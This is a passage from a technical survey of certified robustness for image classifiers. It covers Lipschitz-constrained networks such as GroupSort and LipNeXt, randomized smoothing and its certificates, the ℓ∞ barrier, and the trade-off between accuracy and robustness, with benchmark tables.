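The slope disappears because ReLU replaces one of the two numbers with zero. A network that sorts the numbers instead keeps both and can compute |x| exactly. It first maps x to (x, −x)/√2, which has the same length as x, then puts the larger number first to get (|x|, −|x|)/√2. The last step subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. None of these steps increases distances.

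Anil, Lucas and Grosse introduced sorting activations of this kind under the name GroupSort. They proved that networks with norm-limited layers and GroupSort can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded domain. Their proof does not limit the number of layers, but Cohen and colleagues proved that three are enough for ℓ∞ if the network sorts all the values in a layer together. Brau and colleagues caution that the result by Anil and colleagues is for ℓ∞ and does not immediately extend to the ℓ2 certificates that most of these networks provide.

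ReLU works too if the layers are residual. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖².

With two inputs, W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2, a residual ReLU layer swaps the inputs if x₂ is larger than x₁ and otherwise leaves them unchanged. It therefore sorts the pair, and Murari and colleagues use this to prove that networks with such layers can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded domain in ℓ2.

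The proof requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but doesn't limit the norm of the first layer, whereas earlier implementations limit that norm to 1. Murari and colleagues therefore give a second design, with extra linear layers, in which every constraint is easy to enforce. Each layer needs only three more units than the network has inputs, but the network may need many layers.

The other condition concerns the number of outputs. One score is enough for two classes, since its sign can give the answer. With several scores, the networks of Murari and colleagues can still approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but the approximating network may not be 1-Lipschitz. According to Brau and colleagues, it is still an open question whether 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any such function when there are many classes.

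### A stronger limit for ℓ∞

Under ℓ∞, the problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) considers networks made of linear layers and activations that act on one number at a time. A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ only if the absolute values of the weights feeding each unit sum to at most 1.

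Suppose a classifier must detect whether any of d switches is on. Any two different settings are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart, so a good 1-Lipschitz classifier could certify a radius of 1/2. But if a single layer computes the score, its weights sum to at most 1 in absolute value, so turning on the switch with the smallest weight changes the score by at most 1/d, which is tiny when d is large.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for every non-constant function that depends only on how many of its d binary inputs are 1, there is a dataset on which no such network can certify an ℓ∞ radius above 1/(2d), however many layers it has. With 784 inputs, as in MNIST, this is about 0.0006, far less than one brightness step. The result is a worst case over datasets, so it does not directly limit MNIST classifiers. But MNIST resembles binary data in that many of its pixels are almost black or white, and these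 networks do perform badly on it.

The maximum of d numbers is a 1-Lipschitz function that these networks cannot learn well. On inputs between 0 and 1, their worst-case error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d). Always outputting 1/2 gives a worst-case error of 1/2, so for large d even an enormous network can be only slightly better.

Sorting avoids the limit, but networks that sort only pairs need a depth proportional to d for some functions. Another solution is the ℓ∞-distance network, in which each unit outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a learned point. Two layers of these units can represent any function of d binary inputs. Zhang and colleagues combined both ideas in SortNet, which achieved better certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks across several datasets and ℓ∞ radii. On a variant of ImageNet, it beat the previous best result with 1/22 of the training time.

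### Attention has no global bound

Transformers split an input into tokens, such as patches of an image, and use attention to replace each token with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on products of tokens, so they are more sensitive to changes in the tokens when the tokens are large.

For example, suppose the tokens are 0, R and −R, and the learned matrices are left out. At the first token all three weights are equal, so the output is the plain average of the tokens, which is 0. Raising this token by a small amount δ shifts weight towards R and raises the output by about (2R² + 1)δ/3. The slope is 67 when R is 10 and about 6,667 when R is 100, and it keeps growing with R, so no single number can bound it for all inputs.

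Attention has a bounded slope if the tokens stay within a ball of fixed size (*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, 2025). Pixel values are limited, so a bound exists in practice, but it can be far too large to certify anything useful.

Researchers have tried several replacements for standard attention. In 2021 Kim and colleagues used the squared distance between tokens instead of their product, which gives a finite bound that grows with the number of tokens. LipsFormer (2023) uses a scaled cosine similarity and also replaces layer normalization, whose slope can also become arbitrarily large. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that its version of attention is 1-Lipschitz when all input vectors have length 1, but the bound can grow with longer vectors.

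*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer that is 1-Lipschitz in one token when the others are fixed. An attack on an image can change every patch at once, so a certificate would also need the transformer's separate bound on the effect of the other tokens. That bound is finite but may exceed 1. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

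### LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues use neither attention nor convolution in LipNeXt. They concluded that, when the image wraps around at its edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign.

The theorem is slightly too broad, because on a ring of three pixels the weights −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 also preserve every length. It holds when the kernel is no more than about half as wide as the image, which covers ordinary convolutions. LipNeXt's guarantee does not depend on the theorem, since a shift only rearranges values and so preserves length.

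Each LipNeXt block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix and shifts a quarter of them by one position, with equal shares moving up, down, left and right. It then reverses the first mixing, applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Taking the absolute value of half the channels is equivalent to sorting pairs, apart from a rotation before and after. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the blocks could no longer combine information from different positions.

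Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet, all certified at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Some networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
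| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Hu and colleagues describe LipNeXt's improvement in certified accuracy as 3 percentage points. This is roughly right compared with BRONet trained without generated images, but the lead over BRONet trained with them is only half a point, and LipNeXt has over 20 times as many parameters. However, LipNeXt was trained without generated images, and adding them might improve its accuracy further.

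At an ℓ2 radius of 1, the larger LipNeXt has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. The only earlier network in this comparison, a LiResNet with 51 million parameters, has 18.8% clean accuracy and 14.2% certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, so the 57.0% clean accuracy and the 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 come from different networks.

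On CIFAR-10, the comparison covers three ℓ2 radii. The Cayley and almost-orthogonal networks date from 2021 and 2022.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| Almost-orthogonal | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
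| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt has almost the same clean accuracy as BRONet when the two are about the same size and trained without generated images, but it has higher certified accuracy at every radius, so its advantage does not come only from scale. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size raises its clean accuracy but lowers its certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, the largest LipNeXt beats BRONet by 5.5 points in clean accuracy but only 1.3 points in certified accuracy at radius 108/255. The almost-orthogonal network has the highest certified accuracy at that radius among those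 trained without generated images, but the lowest clean accuracy of all the networks.

Hu and colleagues also varied the network's width and depth on 400 of ImageNet's classes, at an ℓ2 radius of 1. With 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less. At a width of 2,048 channels, going from 8 layers to 64 raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, and 128 layers brought no further gain (26.8%).

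## Smoothing a classifier by averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing changes how a network is used instead of restricting every layer, which is how a 1-Lipschitz network gets its smoothness. The system makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Moving the input a little barely changes which noisy copies are likely, so the share of copies that get each answer can only change gradually.

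Lecuyer and colleagues first proved a guarantee for this method, but it was loose. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee with the largest ℓ2 radius possible from the vote shares alone. The paper calls the original network the base classifier, and the vote over its predictions on noisy inputs the smoothed classifier. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

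### From vote shares to a radius

Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier answers A, the leading class, on a noisy copy of x, and let p_B be the same probability for the runner-up. The vote provably stays with A for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

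*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) derives this radius from a slope bound. For every class, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. A change of length r can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ each. The two values can meet only if 2r/σ is at least the original gap between them, which gives the formula.

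In the worst case, all the votes that A does not get go to B, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. An attacker who moves the input by 0.5 can lower A's share of the votes to no less than 91%. A move of 1.0 can lower it to 63%, and it can't fall to 50% until the move reaches 1.16.

The slope bound holds for any base classifier, however rough, for the following reasons.

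1. The probability p is an average of the base classifier's answers over a cloud of noise centred on x. When x moves, the cloud moves and the answers at each point stay the same. The slope of p therefore depends on the slope of the Gaussian density, which is smooth, and never on the slope of the network. In a direction u of length 1, it equals 1/σ times the average of f(x + σZ)(Z·u), where Z is standard normal noise and f is 1 where the answer is A and 0 elsewhere.
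2. For a given p, this average is largest when the region of A consists of the points farthest along u, which form a half-space. The average is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the normal density. No other arrangement of the same share of votes, smooth or jagged, gives a steeper slope.
3. The function Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) at p. Multiplying the two slopes cancels φ and leaves at most 1/σ.

The transformation by Φ⁻¹ matters because p changes more slowly when it is close to 0 or 1. The slope of p is at most about 0.4/σ, which it reaches at p = 0.5. Using this maximum slope everywhere would certify a radius of only 0.61 in the example, instead of 1.16.

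A smoothed classifier's probabilities can change slowly with the input without strongly favoring any class. Suppose the base classifier divides the input space into a very fine checkerboard, with A on the black cells and B on the white ones. Its decision flips within a tiny distance of every input. After smoothing, each class has a probability of almost exactly 50% everywhere, so the certified radius is close to zero. To get a useful radius, the base classifier must still recognize the image after noise is added.

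Cohen and colleagues also proved that no radius larger than R can be guaranteed without further knowledge of the base classifier, because a linear classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer just beyond R. Real networks are not linear, so they may be robust somewhat farther out. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they changed its answer within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images they tried and within 2R for 53%.

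### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A from this count that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

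The second sample must be new because a class chosen for doing well in one sample tends to have a larger share of the votes there than its true probability. In the example, 99,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of about 0.989 on that probability, and the radius shrinks from 1.16 to just under 1.15.

Sampling also caps the certified radius. Even if all n copies receive the same class, we can conclude only that p_A is at least α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. The cap is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and only about 4.3σ with a million. Certified accuracy therefore drops to zero at the cap, even for a classifier that is robust at any distance because it gives the same answer everywhere.

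The error rate α applies to each certificate, so if the program certifies 10,000 images at α = 0.001, up to ten of the radii could be wrong on average. Unlike CLEVER's estimate, a smoothing certificate isn't made wrong by a steep region too small to sample, because such a region has almost no effect on the share of votes. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and a later section covers how rounding errors can affect it.

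The guarantee covers the vote, so it does not protect a system that runs the base network once on the plain image. A deployed system also only estimates the vote from a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues let the system abstain when the leading class is not clearly ahead, which limits the chance of returning a class other than the true winner. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to bring the vote close enough to a tie that the system abstains.

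### The price of a vote

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies, and 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image. Prediction took only 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet photograph with 100 copies. Brau and colleagues regard the amount of computation and the guarantee being only probabilistic as the main obstacles to using smoothing, since a 1-Lipschitz network certifies its answer in a single pass.

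*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification. The method calculates how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network, which reduces the need for sampling. Such an approximation is safe only if the certificate accounts for its error, because the theorem requires a bound on the real network's vote.

The radius is proportional to σ, but increasing σ adds more noise, which hides more of the image. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet photograph has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1. Networks trained only on clean photographs cannot recognize images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones.

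Smoothing can also make the classifier wrong in small regions where the base classifier is right. Suppose the input is a single number, and the base classifier answers B between 0.7 and 1.3 and A everywhere else. At the input 1, noise with σ = 0.1 gives B 99.7% of the vote. With σ = 1, most of the noisy copies land outside the interval, so B gets only 24% and the smoothed classifier answers A. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) cites earlier findings that a large σ shrinks compact class regions and expands others, which makes accuracy uneven between classes.

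### Better base classifiers

The theorem has not changed since 2019, and most of the progress has come from base classifiers that are more accurate on noisy inputs. Salman and colleagues used adversarial training in which the attacks targeted the average over many noisy copies of the input instead of the base network alone. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%. If the training had failed, the vote would have been less decisive and the certified radii smaller, but still valid.

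A larger gain came from removing the noise before classification. Salman and others had tried this in 2020 with denoisers trained for the purpose. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to recover images from noisy versions. These noisy versions have the form √α x + √(1 − α) Z, where α now denotes a value set by the model's noise schedule. Multiplying a smoothing copy x + σZ by √α gives this form when (1 − α)/α = σ². The system therefore finds the step of the schedule whose α satisfies this equation, rescales the copy, denoises it and passes it to an ordinary classifier.

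The denoiser and the classifier together form another base classifier, so the theorem applies to them unchanged. Carlini and colleagues run the denoiser once per noisy copy instead of in the hundreds of small steps used to generate images. This is faster. It also improves accuracy, probably because each small step adds new noise and introduces detail that was not in the original.

Two later methods address the denoiser's errors. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) smooths the denoised image a second time, locally, and reports 53.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, compared with 36.0% for the best of eight earlier methods. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) shows that the denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. Its method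 adjusts the noise to maximize the classifier's loss after denoising, then trains the classifier on the result.

Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen as follows, at the ℓ2 radii shown.

| Base classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, no retraining (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
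| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on hard noise (2025) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last row comes from 100 test images, so each figure has a standard error of about 4 to 5 percentage points. In the same test, fine-tuning the classifier on ordinary denoised images gave 68% at radius 0.5 and 49% at 1.5, so fine-tuning of any kind accounts for part of the gain over the 2022 figures. Carlini and colleagues call their result the best up to a radius of 2, but an earlier method in their own comparison scored higher at 1.5 (39.8%) and 2.0 (30.4%). Denoising without retraining helped most at small radii.

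For comparison, the 1-Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues certifies 22.4% of ImageNet at radius 1, though without any chance of sampling error.

The corresponding figures for CIFAR-10, again in ℓ2, show no single winner.

| Base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images (2019) | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Adversarial training of the vote (2019) | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% |
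| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier (2022) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on hard noise (2025) | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

The 2022 classifier had 87 million parameters and was trained on a much larger image collection, while the 2025 method used a 110-layer residual network of the kind common in earlier work. Part of the difference at small radii may therefore come from the classifier. In both tables, researchers generally chose the best σ for each radius, so one row can combine results from several systems. For example, Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet system for radius 0.5 had 82.8% clean accuracy, while the one for radius 2 had 60.0%.

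### The barrier for ℓ∞

All these radii are in ℓ2. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms, and they were right about ℓ1, which sums the absolute changes to all the coordinates. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 1, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists 59.4% certified accuracy for an earlier method with uniform noise and 38.8% for one with Laplace noise.

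The simplest approach for ℓ∞ is to convert the Gaussian certificate. A change of at most ε in each of d coordinates has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R certifies an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For an ImageNet photograph, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0026, less than one brightness step.

Three papers from 2020 showed that a different noise distribution cannot avoid this scaling:

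- Blum and colleagues considered any noise that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier. For a given gap between the top two vote shares, the noise in 99% of the coordinates must have a standard deviation at least proportional to ε√d.
- Kumar and colleagues studied a broad family of distributions that draw the noise independently for each coordinate. For ℓp attacks with p above 2, the largest radius they can certify shrinks like 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.
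- Yang and colleagues proved a similar limit for any method that learns about the base classifier only from how often it gives each answer under noise.

On CIFAR-10, the limit still allows useful certificates. Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which is common in attack tests, requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and Salman and colleagues certified 24% of images at 1.75. On ImageNet, the same ℓ∞ radius requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ must then be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

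High resolution partly compensates for this, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same image tolerates more noise. For example, averaging each block of 8 by 8 pixels reduces noise of 3.2 to 0.4, but it also shrinks a photograph from 224 by 224 pixels to 28 by 28. Large ℓ∞ certificates are therefore possible in principle for objects recognizable at low resolution, but the averaging removes fine detail.

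The barrier applies to certificates that treat the base classifier as unknown, so it does not limit methods that use the network's structure, such as the ℓ∞-distance networks of the previous section.

### Adapting the noise to the input

A large σ suits some images and a small σ suits others, so it can help to choose σ separately for each input. But simply running the usual procedure with σ(x) and returning σ(x)Φ⁻¹(p_A) can give a wrong radius, because the theorem compares two votes with the same noise, and the attacker's input may receive a different σ.

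The one-number classifier that outputs B between 0.7 and 1.3 shows the failure. With σ = 1 at the input 0, A gets 85.5% of the vote, so the naive radius is 1.06. With σ = 0.1 at the input 1, the system outputs B, even though 1 is within the supposedly safe radius around 0.

Súkeník and colleagues showed that in high dimensions even a small difference in σ can invalidate the certificate. Gaussian noise in d dimensions nearly always has a length close to σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, this length is about 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and 24.9 at σ = 0.45, and it typically varies by only about 0.35. The two sets of noisy copies therefore lie in separate thin shells. A base classifier could assign class A to one shell and class B to the other, so the vote at one noise level can't be used to infer the vote at the other.

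With p_A = 0.999, no certificate of this general kind is possible on CIFAR-10 if σ at the attacked input is below 95.3% of its value at the original. On ImageNet the limit is 99.4%. Certifying a useful distance requires the two values of σ to be even closer. Súkeník and colleagues concluded that several earlier methods with input-dependent noise had no valid guarantee. They built a sound version in which σ changes very slowly, but it only partly solved the problems of fixed noise.

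A different solution is to keep σ constant near each input and let it change abruptly elsewhere. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that if σ(x) is constant within a distance R_σ of x, and the usual certificate at that noise level gives a radius R_c, then the smaller of R_σ and R_c is a valid radius. They checked their proofs in the proof language Lean. Some earlier methods kept σ constant by storing regions around the inputs they had already seen, so each answer depended on previous queries.

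Sun and colleagues avoid this by treating the choice of σ as a classification problem. They run a first network on noisy copies of the image and take a vote over its outputs to choose one of a few noise levels. Ordinary randomized smoothing certifies that this choice stays the same within a distance R_σ of the image. A second vote, at the chosen noise level, then classifies the image. Each stage may fail with probability α/2, so the total chance of error is at most α. With 10,000 copies, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds with fixed noise.

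On ImageNet, they compared this with fixed noise and with Multiscale, an earlier adaptive method that tries several noise levels and keeps the largest one that yields a certificate. The columns give certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius, and the column for radius 0 gives clean accuracy.

| Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
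| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual, same classifier as fixed | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The fine-tuned dual system beats Multiscale at radii 0.5 to 1.5, but fixed noise of 0.5 does better than both without fine-tuning. With 10,000 noisy copies, fixed noise of 0.5 can't certify any radius above 1.6, so it certifies nothing at radius 2. The dual system can certify images at radius 2, but fixed noise of 1.0 certifies more. On CIFAR-10, however, the fine-tuned dual system beats every fixed noise level at large radii. At radius 1.75 it certifies 8.8% of images, against 7.3% for fixed noise of 1.0, the only fixed level tested that can certify images at that radius.

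## What guaranteed smoothness costs in accuracy

Networks with good certificates make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do, and their certificates cover only some of the images they classify correctly. Better methods could reduce this loss if it comes from the way engineers train and certify networks, but not if a classifier cannot be both accurate and smooth.

### The distance between classes

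In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance between classes in four standard image datasets. For each dataset, they found the smallest distance between two training images of different classes, and the smallest distance between a test image and a training image of a different class.

| Dataset | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Usual attack radius |
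|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

In SVHN, the closest training images from different classes are 0.094 apart once three images are removed, including two copies of one photograph with different labels. Restricted ImageNet, which covers some of ImageNet's classes, also has a few duplicates and very noisy images. Apart from these exceptions, images from different classes are always more than twice the attack radius apart, so the perturbation balls around them do not overlap.

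An accurate and smooth classifier therefore exists for these images. Suppose that any two members of different classes are at least 2r apart, and give class i the score

F_i(x) = −(distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r.

Moving x by some length changes its distance to any set by at most that length, so no score has a slope above 1/r. A member of class c has a score of 0 for c and at most −2 for every other class. If it moves by less than r, its score for c stays above −1 and its other scores stay below −1, so the classifier still picks c. Yang and colleagues state the result for local slopes, but the bound holds everywhere.

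In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues use this kind of result to argue that accuracy, robustness and computationally efficient certification do not conflict in theory, as long as the classes are separated.

### When classes overlap

The best-known argument for an unavoidable trade-off, by Tsipras and colleagues, uses classes that overlap. In their example, the first coordinate of each input matches the class in all but a small share of cases, say 5%. Every other coordinate is a noisy number that averages r for one class and −r for the other. A classifier that combines enough of the noisy coordinates is almost always right. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by 2r can make the noisy coordinates of one class look exactly like those of the other. A classifier that resists this attack has to rely on the first coordinate, so it is wrong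 5% of the time.

Yang and colleagues reply that the result needs an attack radius of at least 2r, while the radii usually used for image datasets are much smaller than the distance between classes. This is a fair answer for the images they measured, but it does not cover every image a deployed system might receive. They acknowledge that close pairs from different classes may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set.

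*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that a classifier with no training errors must be steep between two training points of different classes that lie close together, so even a few such pairs limit how smooth it can be. If the points are 0.01 apart and the lead has to go from +1 to −1 between them, the slope must reach 200. If two copies of one photograph have different labels, no classifier can label both correctly, whatever its slope.

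### The smooth classifier has to be learned

The classifier constructed above needs the distance to every possible member of each class, including images that nobody has collected. With only the training images, it becomes the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the closest training image. A test photograph of a cat in CIFAR-10 is at least 0.22 from every training image of another class, but the nearest training image of a cat may be farther away than the nearest image of another class, and the classifier then mislabels the photograph.

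*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) shows that if some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to δ, then 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d training images are enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and δ = 0.1, this is 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images. Far fewer might be enough, because real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

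They also prove that every learning method faces an exponential requirement on some problem. In their example for 50,000 training inputs, each input has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each randomly +1 or −1, and a fixed table assigns a class to each of the 4.2 million combinations. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign also gives the class.

An ordinary classifier can classify every input correctly using only the sign of the last coordinate. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier needs the table. The training inputs show at most 1.2% of the table's entries, and if the table is random, the classifier can only guess the rest. Averaged over all possible tables, robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6%, although anyone who knew the table could classify every input correctly, even under attack.

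CIFAR-10 has a milder form of this problem. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The last 1,024 of the 3,072 components account for 0.02% of the variance, too little to classify even the training images robustly. An ordinary network trained on them alone still classified 39% of test images correctly, against 10% for guessing. The first 16 components account for 72% of the variance, and a 1-Lipschitz network trained on only these reached 97% certified accuracy on the training images. But an ordinary network trained on the same 16 classified only about 43% of test images correctly. The directions in which the images vary most are therefore easy to fit robustly, but little of what a network learns from them applies to new images.

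Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training has the same problem with new images. With pixel changes of up to 0.031, their CIFAR-10 network withstood attack on about 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. Dropout narrowed this gap. When added to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the output, dropout raised accuracy on attacked test images from 48.6% to 52.3%.

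### The law of robustness

A network can also have too few parameters to be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a function f with p adjustable parameters, fitted to n inputs with d coordinates each. The labels contain random noise with variance σ². If the average squared error on the training data is below σ² by at least ε, the function has fitted some of the noise. With high probability, its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is then at least

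(ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. For n = 60,000, d = 784 and p = 1,000,000, which are the dimensions of MNIST and a small network, the square root is about 6.9. Bringing it down to 1 takes 47 million parameters, one for every pixel value in the training set.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, +1 or −1, and the function must fit them exactly.

1. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small slope takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The chance that one given function with slope L fits all n random labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²).
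2. A family of functions with p parameters of limited size behaves roughly like e^p separate functions.
3. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This is negligible unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

The bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere lie far apart, so a function with a bounded slope can fit every label by placing a smooth bump of the right height on each training point. Storing the points and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, about 47.1 million in the example.

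The figure of 6.9 is not directly comparable with slopes for pixel values between 0 and 1, because the theorem assumes inputs scaled to a diameter of about 1. The calculation also treats all 784 pixels as independent directions, while real digits vary in far fewer. Bubeck and Sellke try effective dimensions between 15 and 150, which would lower the figure to between 0.95 and 3. In what they call a speculative discussion, they estimate that good robust models for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in the largest LipNeXt.

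Depth barely weakens the law when the product of the layers' norms is controlled, as it is in a 1-Lipschitz network. The general bound, which doesn't assume this control, is smaller by a factor of √D for a network with D layers.

The law concerns the global Lipschitz constant, which can be large even if the function is steep in only a few places. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small, so the law does not rule out large local certificates at most inputs. The law also applies only to functions that fit noise, so an engineer can avoid it by stopping training before the model does so. It does not limit accuracy on new images.

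A later paper, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), drops the isoperimetry assumption and obtains a bound of order √(n/p), which does not depend on the dimension. In the MNIST example, this lowers the bound from 6.9 to 0.24, so most of the original bound there comes from the assumption about the data.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. This fits classifiers better, because rescaling the scores does not move the boundary. They prove that if a classifier's training error is well below the lowest error that any classifier in its family can achieve on new data, the average distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)) in high dimensions. Large distances again require about nd parameters. The theorem still assumes isoperimetry and imperfect labels, but a bound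 on average distance says more about typical certificates than a bound on the steepest slope anywhere.

### More data or larger networks

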